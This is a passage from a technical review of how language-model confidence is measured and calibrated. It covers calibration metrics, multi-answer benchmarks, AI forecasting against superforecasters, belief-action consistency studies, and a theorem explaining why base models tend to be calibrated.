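Model A always reports its average accuracy, so it has no calibration error but also no discrimination. It would tie with Model C on ECE alone, while Model B would come first on AUROC alone. B and C have almost the same Brier score, but labelled examples can easily correct B's miscalibration, whereas C's weaker discrimination is harder to fix.

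The small models whose recalibrated stated confidence stayed close to 28% behaved nearly like Model A. Always stating 28% confidence would have given a Brier score of $0.28\times0.72\approx0.20$, and theirs was 0.17. A report of ECE therefore needs to include a Brier score or an AUROC. Other measures, such as task calibration error and the risk at a given coverage, score the decisions people make using the probabilities.

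### Errors from having too few answers

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite set of questions. If each of ten answers has an 80% chance of being correct, the share of correct answers will differ from 0.80 by about 0.10 on average. Six or fewer will be correct 12% of the time, so the ten answers in the example are only weak evidence of overconfidence. With 1,000 answers in the bin, the average difference falls to 0.01.

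These chance differences don't cancel between bins, because ECE takes absolute values before adding. Narrower bins inflate ECE because each holds fewer answers, while wide bins can hide real miscalibration, as in the example with 0.79 and 0.81. The only way to reduce both problems is to use more questions.

### Errors from sampling each answer

Repeated sampling adds a bias that testing more questions does not remove. As described earlier, the top answer's share is too high on average when measured in the samples used to pick it, and tends to be too low when measured in a held-out half. Wang, Xiao and colleagues calculate the size of both biases.

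Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest answers, $p$ their sum, and $n$ the number of samples used to pick the answer. Then $m=\Delta/\sqrt{p/n}$ expresses the gap in units of its approximate sampling error. When the race is close, the average errors are roughly

$$\text{same samples: }+\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{n}}\,\bigl[\varphi(m)-m\,\Phi(-m)\bigr]\qquad\text{held-out half: }-\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{n}}\;m\,\Phi(-m)$$

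where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(-m)$ the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-m$. For Sydney at 0.60 and Canberra at 0.35, $m$ is about 1.15. Reading the confidence off the same 20 samples would give about 0.61 on average, and reading it off a fresh 20 would give about 0.57. Here the remedy is further from the truth than the original. The two errors are the same size at $m\approx0.61$, which with 50 samples is a gap of about 0.09 between the top two answers. When the gap is large, both biases practically vanish.

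In the tests on five commercial models, the two calibration errors approached a common value, one from above and the other from below, as the number of replies per question rose from 10 to 50. The theory predicts this. The held-out error was lower in all 15 combinations of model and question set, and the difference was statistically reliable in 11.

A lower calibration error isn't necessarily a more accurate estimate, however. These models were overconfident, so any method that lowers their confidence also lowers their measured error, but it would raise the measured error of an underconfident model. Even for overconfident models, the held-out error is theoretically further from the true value than the uncorrected error when the gap between the top two answers is moderate (about 0.09 to 0.20 with 50 samples).

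The correction was also small, between 0.006 and 0.020, while the remaining errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. It would not change the conclusion about any of these models, but it could reverse the ranking of two methods whose errors differ by 0.01. The difference between the two readings is largest where the top two answers are nearly tied, so it also helps identify questions on which the model is undecided.

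### Questions with several right answers

All these scores depend on how answers are marked. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked 20 times to name an over-the-counter headache drug. It answers ibuprofen 12 times, acetaminophen 6 times and something wrong twice. Eighteen of the answers are right, but acetaminophen gets a confidence of only 0.30 because it makes up 6 of the 20.

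Both drugs can be right here, but the usual reading of the shares assumes that only one answer can be, so a reply naming one drug counts against the other. A model that rated each drug separately could give both a 0.95 chance of being right without contradiction.

To measure the effect, Wang, Ni and colleagues built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions in six subject areas, including awards, political offices and rivers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds right answers while leaving the type of question the same. Each area has 500 questions with one right answer, and as many with two, four and six. Fifteen ways of measuring confidence, tried on nine models, mostly showed the same pattern. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent:

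| Right answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Average agreement went from 3 points above accuracy to 26 points below it. The other two readouts changed little and stayed far too high. Agreement fell by 15 points for this model but by only 6 for the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model can produce more of the right answers and alternates between them. All nine models date from 2024, but the larger drop in the larger model gives some reason to expect the problem in newer models too.

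Semantic Confidence Aggregation computes each sampled reply's probability from its token probabilities and adds these up to get the confidence, instead of using the leading answer's share of the samples. Two replies, "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", with a probability of 0.45 each give a confidence of 0.90, while 20 different names with a probability of 0.02 each give 0.40. Sample shares can't be used in this sum because they add up to 1 for every question. The method originally grouped the replies by meaning and dropped the unlikely groups, but the plain sum worked just as well.

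On Llama 3.1 70B, agreement had an AUROC of 0.802 on questions with a single right answer and 0.753 on the full mixture. Summing raised these modestly, to 0.805 and 0.767. AUROC measures only discrimination, although Wang, Ni and colleagues report it as calibration. The sum can also be equally high whether a model splits its probability between two right answers or between a right answer and a wrong one. If a model gave Sydney and Canberra a probability of 0.45 each as Australia's capital, the sum would also be 0.90, although only Canberra is right. The method's good results on single-answer questions suggest that such even splits are less common than errors scattered over many unlikely replies.

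### Errors in the answer key

An answer key that omits right answers makes a model look overconfident. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of its answers and is right 95% of the time, but the key wrongly rejects 5% of the right answers. The model's measured accuracy would be about 90%, so it would appear to have an ECE of about 0.05 even though it is perfectly calibrated. Adding more questions wouldn't help, because the key would keep rejecting right answers at the same rate. For a very accurate model, most of the measured error can come from the key.

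Reducing such faults takes a lot of work. MACE draws most of its facts from Wikidata, a public database, and automatic filters discarded 92.4% of the material. Ten experts then checked the rest by hand and removed another 19% of the subjects.

### Forecasts of events that have not happened yet

A model may also have seen a test question and its answer in training, in which case high confidence shows only that it memorized the answer. Questions about future events avoid this problem because nobody knows the answer when the model gives its probability. Researchers score the probability once the outcome is known.

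The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, the test has "market" questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and "dataset" questions that a program generates from databases, for example of share prices. The published score is a Brier Index from 0 to 100, adjusted for question difficulty. Before that adjustment, a Brier score $B$ corresponds to an index of $100\times(1-\sqrt B)$, so a forecaster who always answers 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50.

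The human standard is superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier report on the benchmark, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. Around April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported scores on market questions alone of roughly 0.059 for the best AI system and 0.039 for the superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison.

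By July 2026, the difference in accuracy between the leading AI systems and superforecasters was too small to detect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* tested whether these systems were less accurate than the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

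That report gives ranks and p-values but no Brier scores. The company Lightning Rod quotes overall index scores from one week's leaderboard of 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for its own model, Foresight-v3. These correspond to adjusted Brier scores of about 0.094 and 0.104.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a separate contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was 20 points. These points come from a version of the logarithmic score, so they can't be converted into a difference in Brier scores.

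Neither result proves that people and machines are equally good, since a test can fail to find a difference because it has too few questions. ForecastBench's superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the ones AI systems answer now. The comparison therefore depends on the adjustment for difficulty, and the Forecasting Research Institute says the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Some superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also point out that, with so many AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Early rankings have also shifted, with four Google DeepMind models above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026 and only one a month later.

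The top entries are more than single models, which is the main limit on what their scores show about whether a model's own answer distribution tracks the truth. Cassi's system searches for current information, combines several models' forecasts and has another model produce the final number. Its accuracy shows that a system built from language models can give good probabilities, but not that the spread of one model's replies is calibrated.

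The published totals don't separate miscalibration from resolution either. A forecaster who answers only 0 or 1 and is wrong on 10% of events has a Brier score of 0.10 and an ECE of 0.10. Another who answers only 0.11 or 0.89, and whose events happen at those rates, has nearly the same Brier score but an ECE of 0.

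## Whether the spread of answers measures the model's own uncertainty

All the scores above need an answer key. An answer key can't show whether the spread of a model's answers measures its own uncertainty, because a model can be unsure of an answer that happens to be right. To find out, we have to look at what makes the answers vary and whether the probabilities read out of a model predict what it does in other situations.

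### Where the spread comes from

The model that named Sydney in 12 of 20 replies seems to lack knowledge, with some information pointing to each city but not enough to settle the question. Other causes can produce the same counts. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Georgia, and a model with accurate information about both the country and the state answers Tbilisi 12 times and Atlanta 7 times, and once asks which Georgia the user means. The question is ambiguous, and the spread reflects how the model interprets it. The question about headache drugs was clear but had several right answers. A model that is able to add can also give different totals for a long sum because it sometimes drops a digit in its working.

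A model's answers can vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks knowledge, and only the second is what people normally mean by being unsure of a fact. A tester can often identify the cause by changing the question. If a model asked for the capital of Georgia sometimes answers Atlanta and sometimes Tbilisi, adding "the country in the Caucasus" should make Atlanta disappear. Adding "the country in Oceania" to a question about the capital of Australia would not help a model choose between Sydney and Canberra.

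The best-known measure of spread can't make these distinctions. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in *Nature* in 2024 to detect answers that a model makes up. The method samples several replies, groups those that imply each other, and computes the entropy of the groups:

$$H(x)=-\sum_k \pi_x(k)\ln \pi_x(k)$$

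The entropy is 0 when every reply gives the same answer, and $\ln K$ when $K$ answers are equally likely. For the Australian distribution it is

$$-(0.60\ln0.60+0.35\ln0.35+0.05\ln0.05)\approx0.82$$

out of a maximum of $\ln3\approx1.10$. Grouping matters a good deal here. If the method treated the three wordings for Sydney and the two for Canberra as different answers, the entropy would be 1.61, and the model would look far less certain than it is.

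The formula contains only probabilities, so the question about Georgia also scores 0.82, as would a model that gave Canberra 0.60 and Sydney 0.35. A model that repeats one wrong answer 20 times scores 0. High semantic entropy therefore shows that the answers vary in meaning, but not why they vary.

### Spread from sampled reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token of that reasoning is a random draw. If $R$ is the reasoning text and $A$ the answer, the entropy of the answers has two parts:

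$$H(A)=H(A\mid R)+I(A;R)$$

$H(A\mid R)$ is the average entropy that remains after the reasoning is written, and the mutual information $I(A;R)$ is the entropy that comes from differences between reasoning texts. Suppose that, in the Australian example, 60% of the reasoning texts always lead the model to Sydney, 35% to Canberra and 5% to Melbourne. Then $H(A\mid R)$ is 0, and $I(A;R)$ is the total entropy, 0.82. A tester who sampled 20 answers after a single reasoning text would conclude that the model was certain.

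Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, observed something close to this in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a small text grid, collecting a key to open a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four moves. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter, and the most probable move changed about six times before settling. When they combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that had originally followed that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from that prompt. The probability measured at the end of one chain of reasoning therefore mostly describes that chain. To capture the variation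 between chains, a tester has to resample the whole reply, including the reasoning.

Whether that variation counts as the *model's* uncertainty is partly a matter of definition. In Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, about half of the variation in stated probabilities came from the reasoning text. Replies given after one text still helped to predict decisions made after a different text on the same case, though replies given after the same text as the decision usually predicted it better. So the belief depends on both the model and the particular conversation.

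### How firmly a probability is held

Even when the spread comes entirely from missing knowledge, one probability can't show how easily new evidence would change it. Imagine two coins. Someone has tossed the first 1,000 times and got 500 heads, and nobody has tossed the second. If every possible bias was equally likely at the outset, an observer who has seen $k$ heads in $n$ tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

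$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

which is 0.50 for both coins. Now each coin lands heads ten times in a row. The probability for the familiar coin rises to $511/1012\approx0.505$, and for the unknown coin to $11/12\approx0.92$. Before those tosses, both would have had the same answer distribution and the same entropy.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They measured both in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. In each test they gave a model evidence about a coin, such as a written-out record of 64 tosses or a one-line summary of the counts, then added the same new tosses, usually 16, and asked for an estimate again. They fitted a straight line to the results,

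$$p_{\text{after}}=c+a\,\pi+S\,\kappa$$

where $\pi$ is the share of heads in the old evidence and $\kappa$ the share in the new. The slope $a$ measures how much the old evidence still counts, and $S$ how much the new evidence counts. With $m$ new tosses, the weight of the old belief is $w=m\,a/S$. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, $a=64/82$ and $S=16/82$, so $w=64$, as it should be.

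The models' weights were often far from 64. They also depended on whether the prompt asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the probability of heads on the next toss, which are the same question to an ideal observer. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
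| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones. In a more direct comparison that needs no fitted line, Li and colleagues picked records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models tested, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. Only Qwen3-32B moved both estimates by the right amount.

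Their explanation is that these models don't store how much evidence lies behind an answer and have to recover it each time from the text in front of them. Several results support this. When they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from the later positions in Llama 3.1 8B, the belief lost about 70% of its weight, although the model had already processed the hidden tosses. They also used steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, to install a belief without any text. In both 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses removed most of the installed belief, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. But in Qwen3.8-27B the installed belief lasted as well as an ordinary one, so the explanation may not hold for every architecture.

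The problem largely disappears if the model reasons first. Three of the larger models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a record or a summary. Among the commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the corresponding record.

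The experiment used only coins described in the prompt. A model's 0.60 probability that Sydney is Australia's capital comes from training, and nobody can recover the evidence behind it from the question. The experiment therefore doesn't show how firm that probability is, but it does show that we can't judge its firmness from the number alone.

Models can also revise badly on more realistic material. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models some of a patient's measurements, read out each model's probability of diabetes, and then revealed the remaining measurements. In every model except GPT-4o, the revised probability predicted the diagnosis worse than the original.

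### Predicting decisions from one inferred belief

Smolin and Wilder inferred one number for each case in their three domains and used it to predict a model's replies to other prompts. Three of the 16 prompts asked how likely something was, with the answer given as a number, one of five ranges, or one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. One of these gave no rule for when to act. The other 12 specified when to act through a probability threshold, the payoffs of a bet, or how much worse one possible error was than the other. Each of these three versions used four thresholds, from 5% to 33.3%.

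They assume that each case has a hidden belief $z$ between 0 and 1. Stated probabilities scatter around $z$, and the probability of a yes to decision prompt $j$ follows

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0$$

The two constants determine the belief at which yes and no are equally likely, and $\beta_j$ determines how abruptly the model switches from no to yes as its belief rises. If the two answers are equally likely at a belief of one third and $\beta_j=4$, the model says yes 94% of the time when its belief is 0.5 and 6% of the time when its belief is 0.2.

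Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on about two thirds of the cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three probability replies alone and predicted all 13 decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the probability replies. For highly capable models, the concordance index mentioned earlier (the share of correct rankings) was 80 to 95%, and $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions accounted for, was 60 to 90%. Neither a second hidden number per case nor more flexible curves improved the predictions. In the most capable models, a version of the formula fitted on two domains also worked well on the third, where $R^2$ was roughly 60 to 80%.

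They also checked how much of this performance a single stated probability could recover. Suppose the belief inferred from all the other replies ranks 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranks 87% correctly. Guessing would rank 50% correctly, so the stated probability recovers $0.37/0.40$, or about 93%, of the improvement over guessing. The actual figure was over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones.

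The stronger models switched more abruptly, so the share of yes replies in repeated samples can misstate their beliefs. With the switch at 0.5 and $\beta_j=10$, a model with a belief of 0.60 would answer yes 98% of the time, even though it could state 0.60 correctly when asked. A model that consistently gives its best guess will produce little spread however unsure it is. Low spread is therefore at most weak evidence of certainty in a model that acts decisively. However, Smolin and Wilder studied only decisions between two options, and a model answering open questions may behave differently.

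### Where stated beliefs and actions diverge

Other studies found much less agreement between beliefs and actions. Pal and colleagues asked models Metaculus forecasting questions that opened after the models' training data ended. They obtained each model's probability for each event, told the model the market's probability, and asked it to bet according to its own beliefs. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.70 when the market gives it 0.55 should bet on it happening. To maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, the model should stake $(0.70-0.55)/(1-0.55)$, or a third, of its money.

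No model bet on the side its stated belief favoured in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models often bet against their stated beliefs in a majority of cases. Poor arithmetic about stakes can't explain this, since only the choice of side counted. The models' bets also agreed closely with each other across two payoff rules, so they weren't random. One possible explanation is that a model treats the market price as evidence. If it moved its belief part of the way toward the price, it should still bet on the same side, but if it accepted the price entirely, it would have no reason to prefer either side and small influences could decide the bet.

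In another test, Pal and colleagues told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it kept the answer. A consistent model should defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. They scored this from −1, where greater confidence always goes with less defence, to 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four question sets and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. For three open models they measured confidence both by sampling and by token probability:

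| Model | SimpleQA, sampling | SimpleQA, token probability | Average of four sets, sampling | Average of four sets, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | −0.89 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

On SimpleQA, Llama looks fairly consistent with one readout and almost perfectly inconsistent with the other.

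A stricter test is whether a stated probability includes all the information the model uses in deciding. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. In a separate conversation, the model diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. Of those 40, 18 have it, compared with 12 of the other 60. The stated probability is calibrated, but the diagnoses separate patients at 45% risk from patients at 20% risk, so the model used information that its 30% left out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can't happen if a roughly rational agent acts on the probability it reports, whatever its goals. A sophisticated agent could misreport and still pass the test, so passing wouldn't prove that a report is honest.

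They tested four models on four diagnostic tasks, and all 16 combinations failed. To measure the size of the failures, they predicted the true diagnosis from the model's stated probability, first alone and then together with the model's decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5. The reduction also varied by task, averaging 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't fix the failures. In most combinations, though, the decisions shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose, and only Llama on the fever cases clearly violated this.

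Okcu and colleagues looked for the same divergence inside a model. They trained probes to read its beliefs about the grid from its activations and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move under those beliefs minus that of the move the model made. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when they forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning, with entropy rising from 1.49 to 2.09, so the closer match between beliefs and moves must have come from how the model used its information.

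The size of this gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the other evidence doesn't depend on those values. In three cases, the model correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen and still moved into it. In the part of the experiment that also tracked the model's reports about its surroundings, its most likely move changed 682 times during reasoning, but at least one of six reports switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases.

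### Why the studies disagree

Capability explains only some of the conflict. Smolin and Wilder found that consistency rose with general capability, and Yamin and colleagues found their largest failures in Llama 4 Scout. Pal and colleagues tested nothing newer than Gemini 2.5, so part of their result may be out of date. But GPT-4o was among the most consistent models in defending its answers and among the least consistent in betting, and the largest open models in the coin experiments had the same trouble with weight as the smallest.

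The tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder put all the evidence in the prompt, set the payoffs of each bet, and include no market price that the model might use instead of its own estimate. In the answer-defence test, the model has to weigh its confidence against a user's objection, and some models give in more easily than others for reasons unrelated to the facts.

The clearest evidence points to the readout, meaning how confidence is measured. Llama scored both 0.64 and −0.89 on SimpleQA for the same questions and the same kind of behaviour, so only the readout can explain the difference. Pal and colleagues often read a belief from a single forced token, T or F, while Smolin and Wilder always let the model reason first. Reasoning brought beliefs and actions closer together in the grid experiment too.

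The studies also measure success differently. A concordance index measures whether the order is right, and the fitted constants correct for any steady difference between what a model states and how it acts. A model that states 0.70 but acts as if it believed 0.50 could do well on that measure and still bet against its stated belief whenever the market price was 0.60. Similarly, one stated probability can recover over 90% of the predictive performance even when a sensitive test detects that something is missing. Nobody has yet run all these tests on the same models with the same readouts, so how much each factor contributes is unknown. For now, the case for treating a model's probability as its own uncertainty is strongest for recent, highly capable models that reason before stating a number, and weaker for small models and for confidence read from a single token.

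### A faithful report can still be miscalibrated

Suppose a model passes every one of these tests. It states a 40% chance of kidney disease for each of 100 patients. When told to screen anyone with at least a one-in-three chance, it screens all 100. It accepts a bet that wins two points or loses one, declines a bet at even odds, and gives the same 40% however often someone asks. Then the laboratory results arrive, and 18 of the 100 have the disease. (These figures are invented.)

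The 40% matched the belief behind the model's decisions, but it was 22 percentage points too high. Yamin and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a decision maker can sincerely hold miscalibrated beliefs. Replacing every 40% with 18% would correct the forecast, but if the model kept making the same decisions, the corrected number would no longer match the belief behind them.

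## Why next-token training can produce calibrated answers

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' short answers are usually well calibrated, even though the models are trained only to predict the next token, not to estimate how often their answers are right. They argue that this happens because a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss with a simple change, and training tends to find simple changes. Good token probabilities don't guarantee good answer probabilities, though. Trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, have naturally calibrated word probabilities but mostly write gibberish (Kalai and Vempala, 2023, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*).

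### How miscalibration raises the loss

The training loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, also called the logarithmic score. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so the token losses add up to the logarithmic score of the reply. Training on single tokens therefore also rewards accurate probabilities for whole answers.

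Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.70 on each of 1,000 questions, and the top answer is right on only 600. The part of the loss that depends on this 0.70 averages

$$-(0.6\ln0.70+0.4\ln0.30)\approx0.696$$

If the model lowered the top answer's total probability to 0.60 and raised all the other answers in proportion, the average would be

$$-(0.6\ln0.60+0.4\ln0.40)\approx0.673$$

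The loss would rise on the 600 questions where the top answer is right and fall by more on the other 400. The average loss would fall by about 0.023 per question, without the model having to learn any new facts.

Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a theorem by considering every adjustment of the same kind. A rule $\tau$ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. On a question where the model's confidence is $c$, the adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by $e^{\tau(c)}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, the best multiplier is 0.643, which corresponds to $\tau(0.70)\approx-0.44$. A model is locally loss-optimal if no such rule lowers its expected loss. The theorem is that, on any given distribution of questions and answers,

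$$\text{the model is confidence-calibrated over answer classes}\iff\text{it is locally loss-optimal}$$

The proof is short when there is only one level of confidence. If a share $a$ of the top answers is right, multiplying their probabilities by $e^{t}$ changes the average loss by

$$\Delta(t)=\ln\bigl(1+c\,(e^{t}-1)\bigr)-a\,t$$

The slope of this curve at $t=0$ is $c-a$. If confidence and accuracy differ, the slope isn't zero, so a small step in one direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no step lowers the loss. With several levels of confidence, the same argument applies to each level separately.

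A more general version of the theorem covers models that are only nearly calibrated. For this loss, it implies that if a model's calibration error is $E$, some adjustment could lower its loss by at least $2E^2$. In the example, $E$ is 0.10, so the minimum reduction is 0.02, slightly below the actual reduction of 0.023. If no adjustment could lower a model's loss by more than 0.002, its calibration error would be at most about 0.03.

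A locally loss-optimal model may still be far from the best possible one, because the adjustments can only rescale the top answer according to its confidence. Model A from the earlier comparison is locally loss-optimal, although it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all.

### From the theorem to a trained model

The theorem doesn't imply that training produces a locally loss-optimal model. The full explanation has three steps, and only the last has a complete proof.

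| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own answer distribution, the adjustments are easy for it to learn. | Proof that a small addition to the model could compute them, but not that training would find it |
| If the adjustments are easy to learn, training leaves none that would still lower the loss. | Assumption, with a proof of a weaker claim |
| If no adjustment lowers the loss, the model is calibrated, and the reverse. | Proof |

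The first step is needed because a model writes one token at a time, while the adjustments concern whole answers. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Turkey, and the model gives Istanbul 0.70 and Ankara 0.30. It can begin its reply with "Istanbul", "Ankara" or "The", and after "The" the two answers are still 70% and 30% likely. To lower Istanbul to 0.60, the model has to change the probability of each possible first token $w$ as follows:

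$$p_{\text{new}}(w)\propto p(w)\,\bigl[1+(e^{\tau(c)}-1)\,g(w)\bigr]$$

Here $g(w)$ is the probability that a reply beginning with $w$ gives the top answer. It is 1 for "Istanbul", 0 for "Ankara" and 0.70 for "The". With a multiplier of 0.643, the bracketed term is 0.643, 1 and 0.75 respectively. After rescaling, "Istanbul" becomes 14% less likely and "Ankara" 33% more likely, while the probability of "The" stays the same. If the reply begins with "The", the model makes the same kind of change at the next token.

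To do this, the model must estimate its confidence, 0.70, before its first token, because the size of the adjustment depends on it. It must also predict which answer is likely to follow each possible first token. It can make the adjustment without having learned that the capital is Ankara. Predicting its own answers is fairly easy when the reply is the name of a city, and much harder when the answer comes after a page of calculations.

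The second step assumes that training doesn't miss easy improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Błasiok and others. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then those adjustments can't improve the best network among slightly larger ones. Real training isn't guaranteed to find that network, but the assumption only requires that training leave no simple gains unused, which is weaker than requiring it to find the best possible model.

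This argument concerns the loss on new text, not on text the model has memorised. Nakkiran and colleagues use this distinction to explain why image classifiers are often overconfident while base language models aren't. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about accuracy, and often continue training after the held-out loss starts to rise.

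The test questions should also resemble the training text. Strictly, the theory applies only to a model trained on the same distribution of questions and answers as the test. No base model trains only on trivia or school mathematics, so the argument assumes that the training text is large and varied enough to include similar material. To be calibrated on several sets of questions at once, a model must also be able to identify which set a question resembles. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it doesn't meet this condition.

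The explanation covers only confidence calibration. A similar theorem holds for distribution calibration, but its adjustments depend on the probabilities of all the answers, and there are too many possible adjustments for a model to learn from a realistic amount of data. The theory therefore gives no reason to trust the probability of the second or third most likely answer as much as that of the most likely one.

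### Three predictions and their tests

Nakkiran and colleagues derived three predictions: base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, training on preferences or rewards can break this calibration, and reasoning before the answer can also break it. They tested the predictions in over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. Most models had both a base version and an instruct version, which is post-trained to follow instructions.

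Of the four datasets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA contain factual questions, GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level mathematics. Every prompt included five solved examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning (chain-of-thought). Chain-of-thought was used only for mathematics. Confidence was measured by sampling 50 replies per question at a temperature of 1, and calibration by the smoothed calibration error with a fixed width of 0.05.

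The first prediction held in nearly every case. Base models were well calibrated on all four datasets when they answered directly, with little difference between one-word and full-sentence answers. This fits the theory, which requires the model to predict the meaning of its answer but not the wording.

On OpenMathInstruct-2, the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 when they answered directly, and between 0.20 and 0.23 when they reasoned first. The instruct versions had errors of about 0.5 or more when they answered directly.

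The best evidence for the second prediction comes from comparing the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 with two versions that had further training. The first was trained on example replies (supervised fine-tuning). The second also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as the original training, so the theory still applies, and the version with only this training stayed fairly well calibrated. DPO doesn't use a proper scoring rule, and the version trained with it was clearly miscalibrated. Post-training therefore doesn't by itself cause miscalibration, although this comparison covers only one small model from 2023. Most of the other miscalibrated instruct models were overconfident, as expected if rewards concentrate probability on the answers that score best.

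Reasoning before answering made base models *under*confident on mathematics. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the correct total and the other 20 make various mistakes. The top answer is right, but its confidence is only 0.60. If nearly all the questions go this way, accuracy is close to 100% at a confidence of 0.60. To fix this, a model would have to favour chains that lead to its most common answer, but it usually can't identify that answer when it writes the first word. The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so the mathematics itself isn't the cause. Instruct models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

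These last two predictions are weaker than the first because the theory gives a reason to expect calibration under certain conditions but doesn't determine what happens without them. A well-calibrated instruct model therefore wouldn't have refuted it.

### Predicting calibration without an answer key

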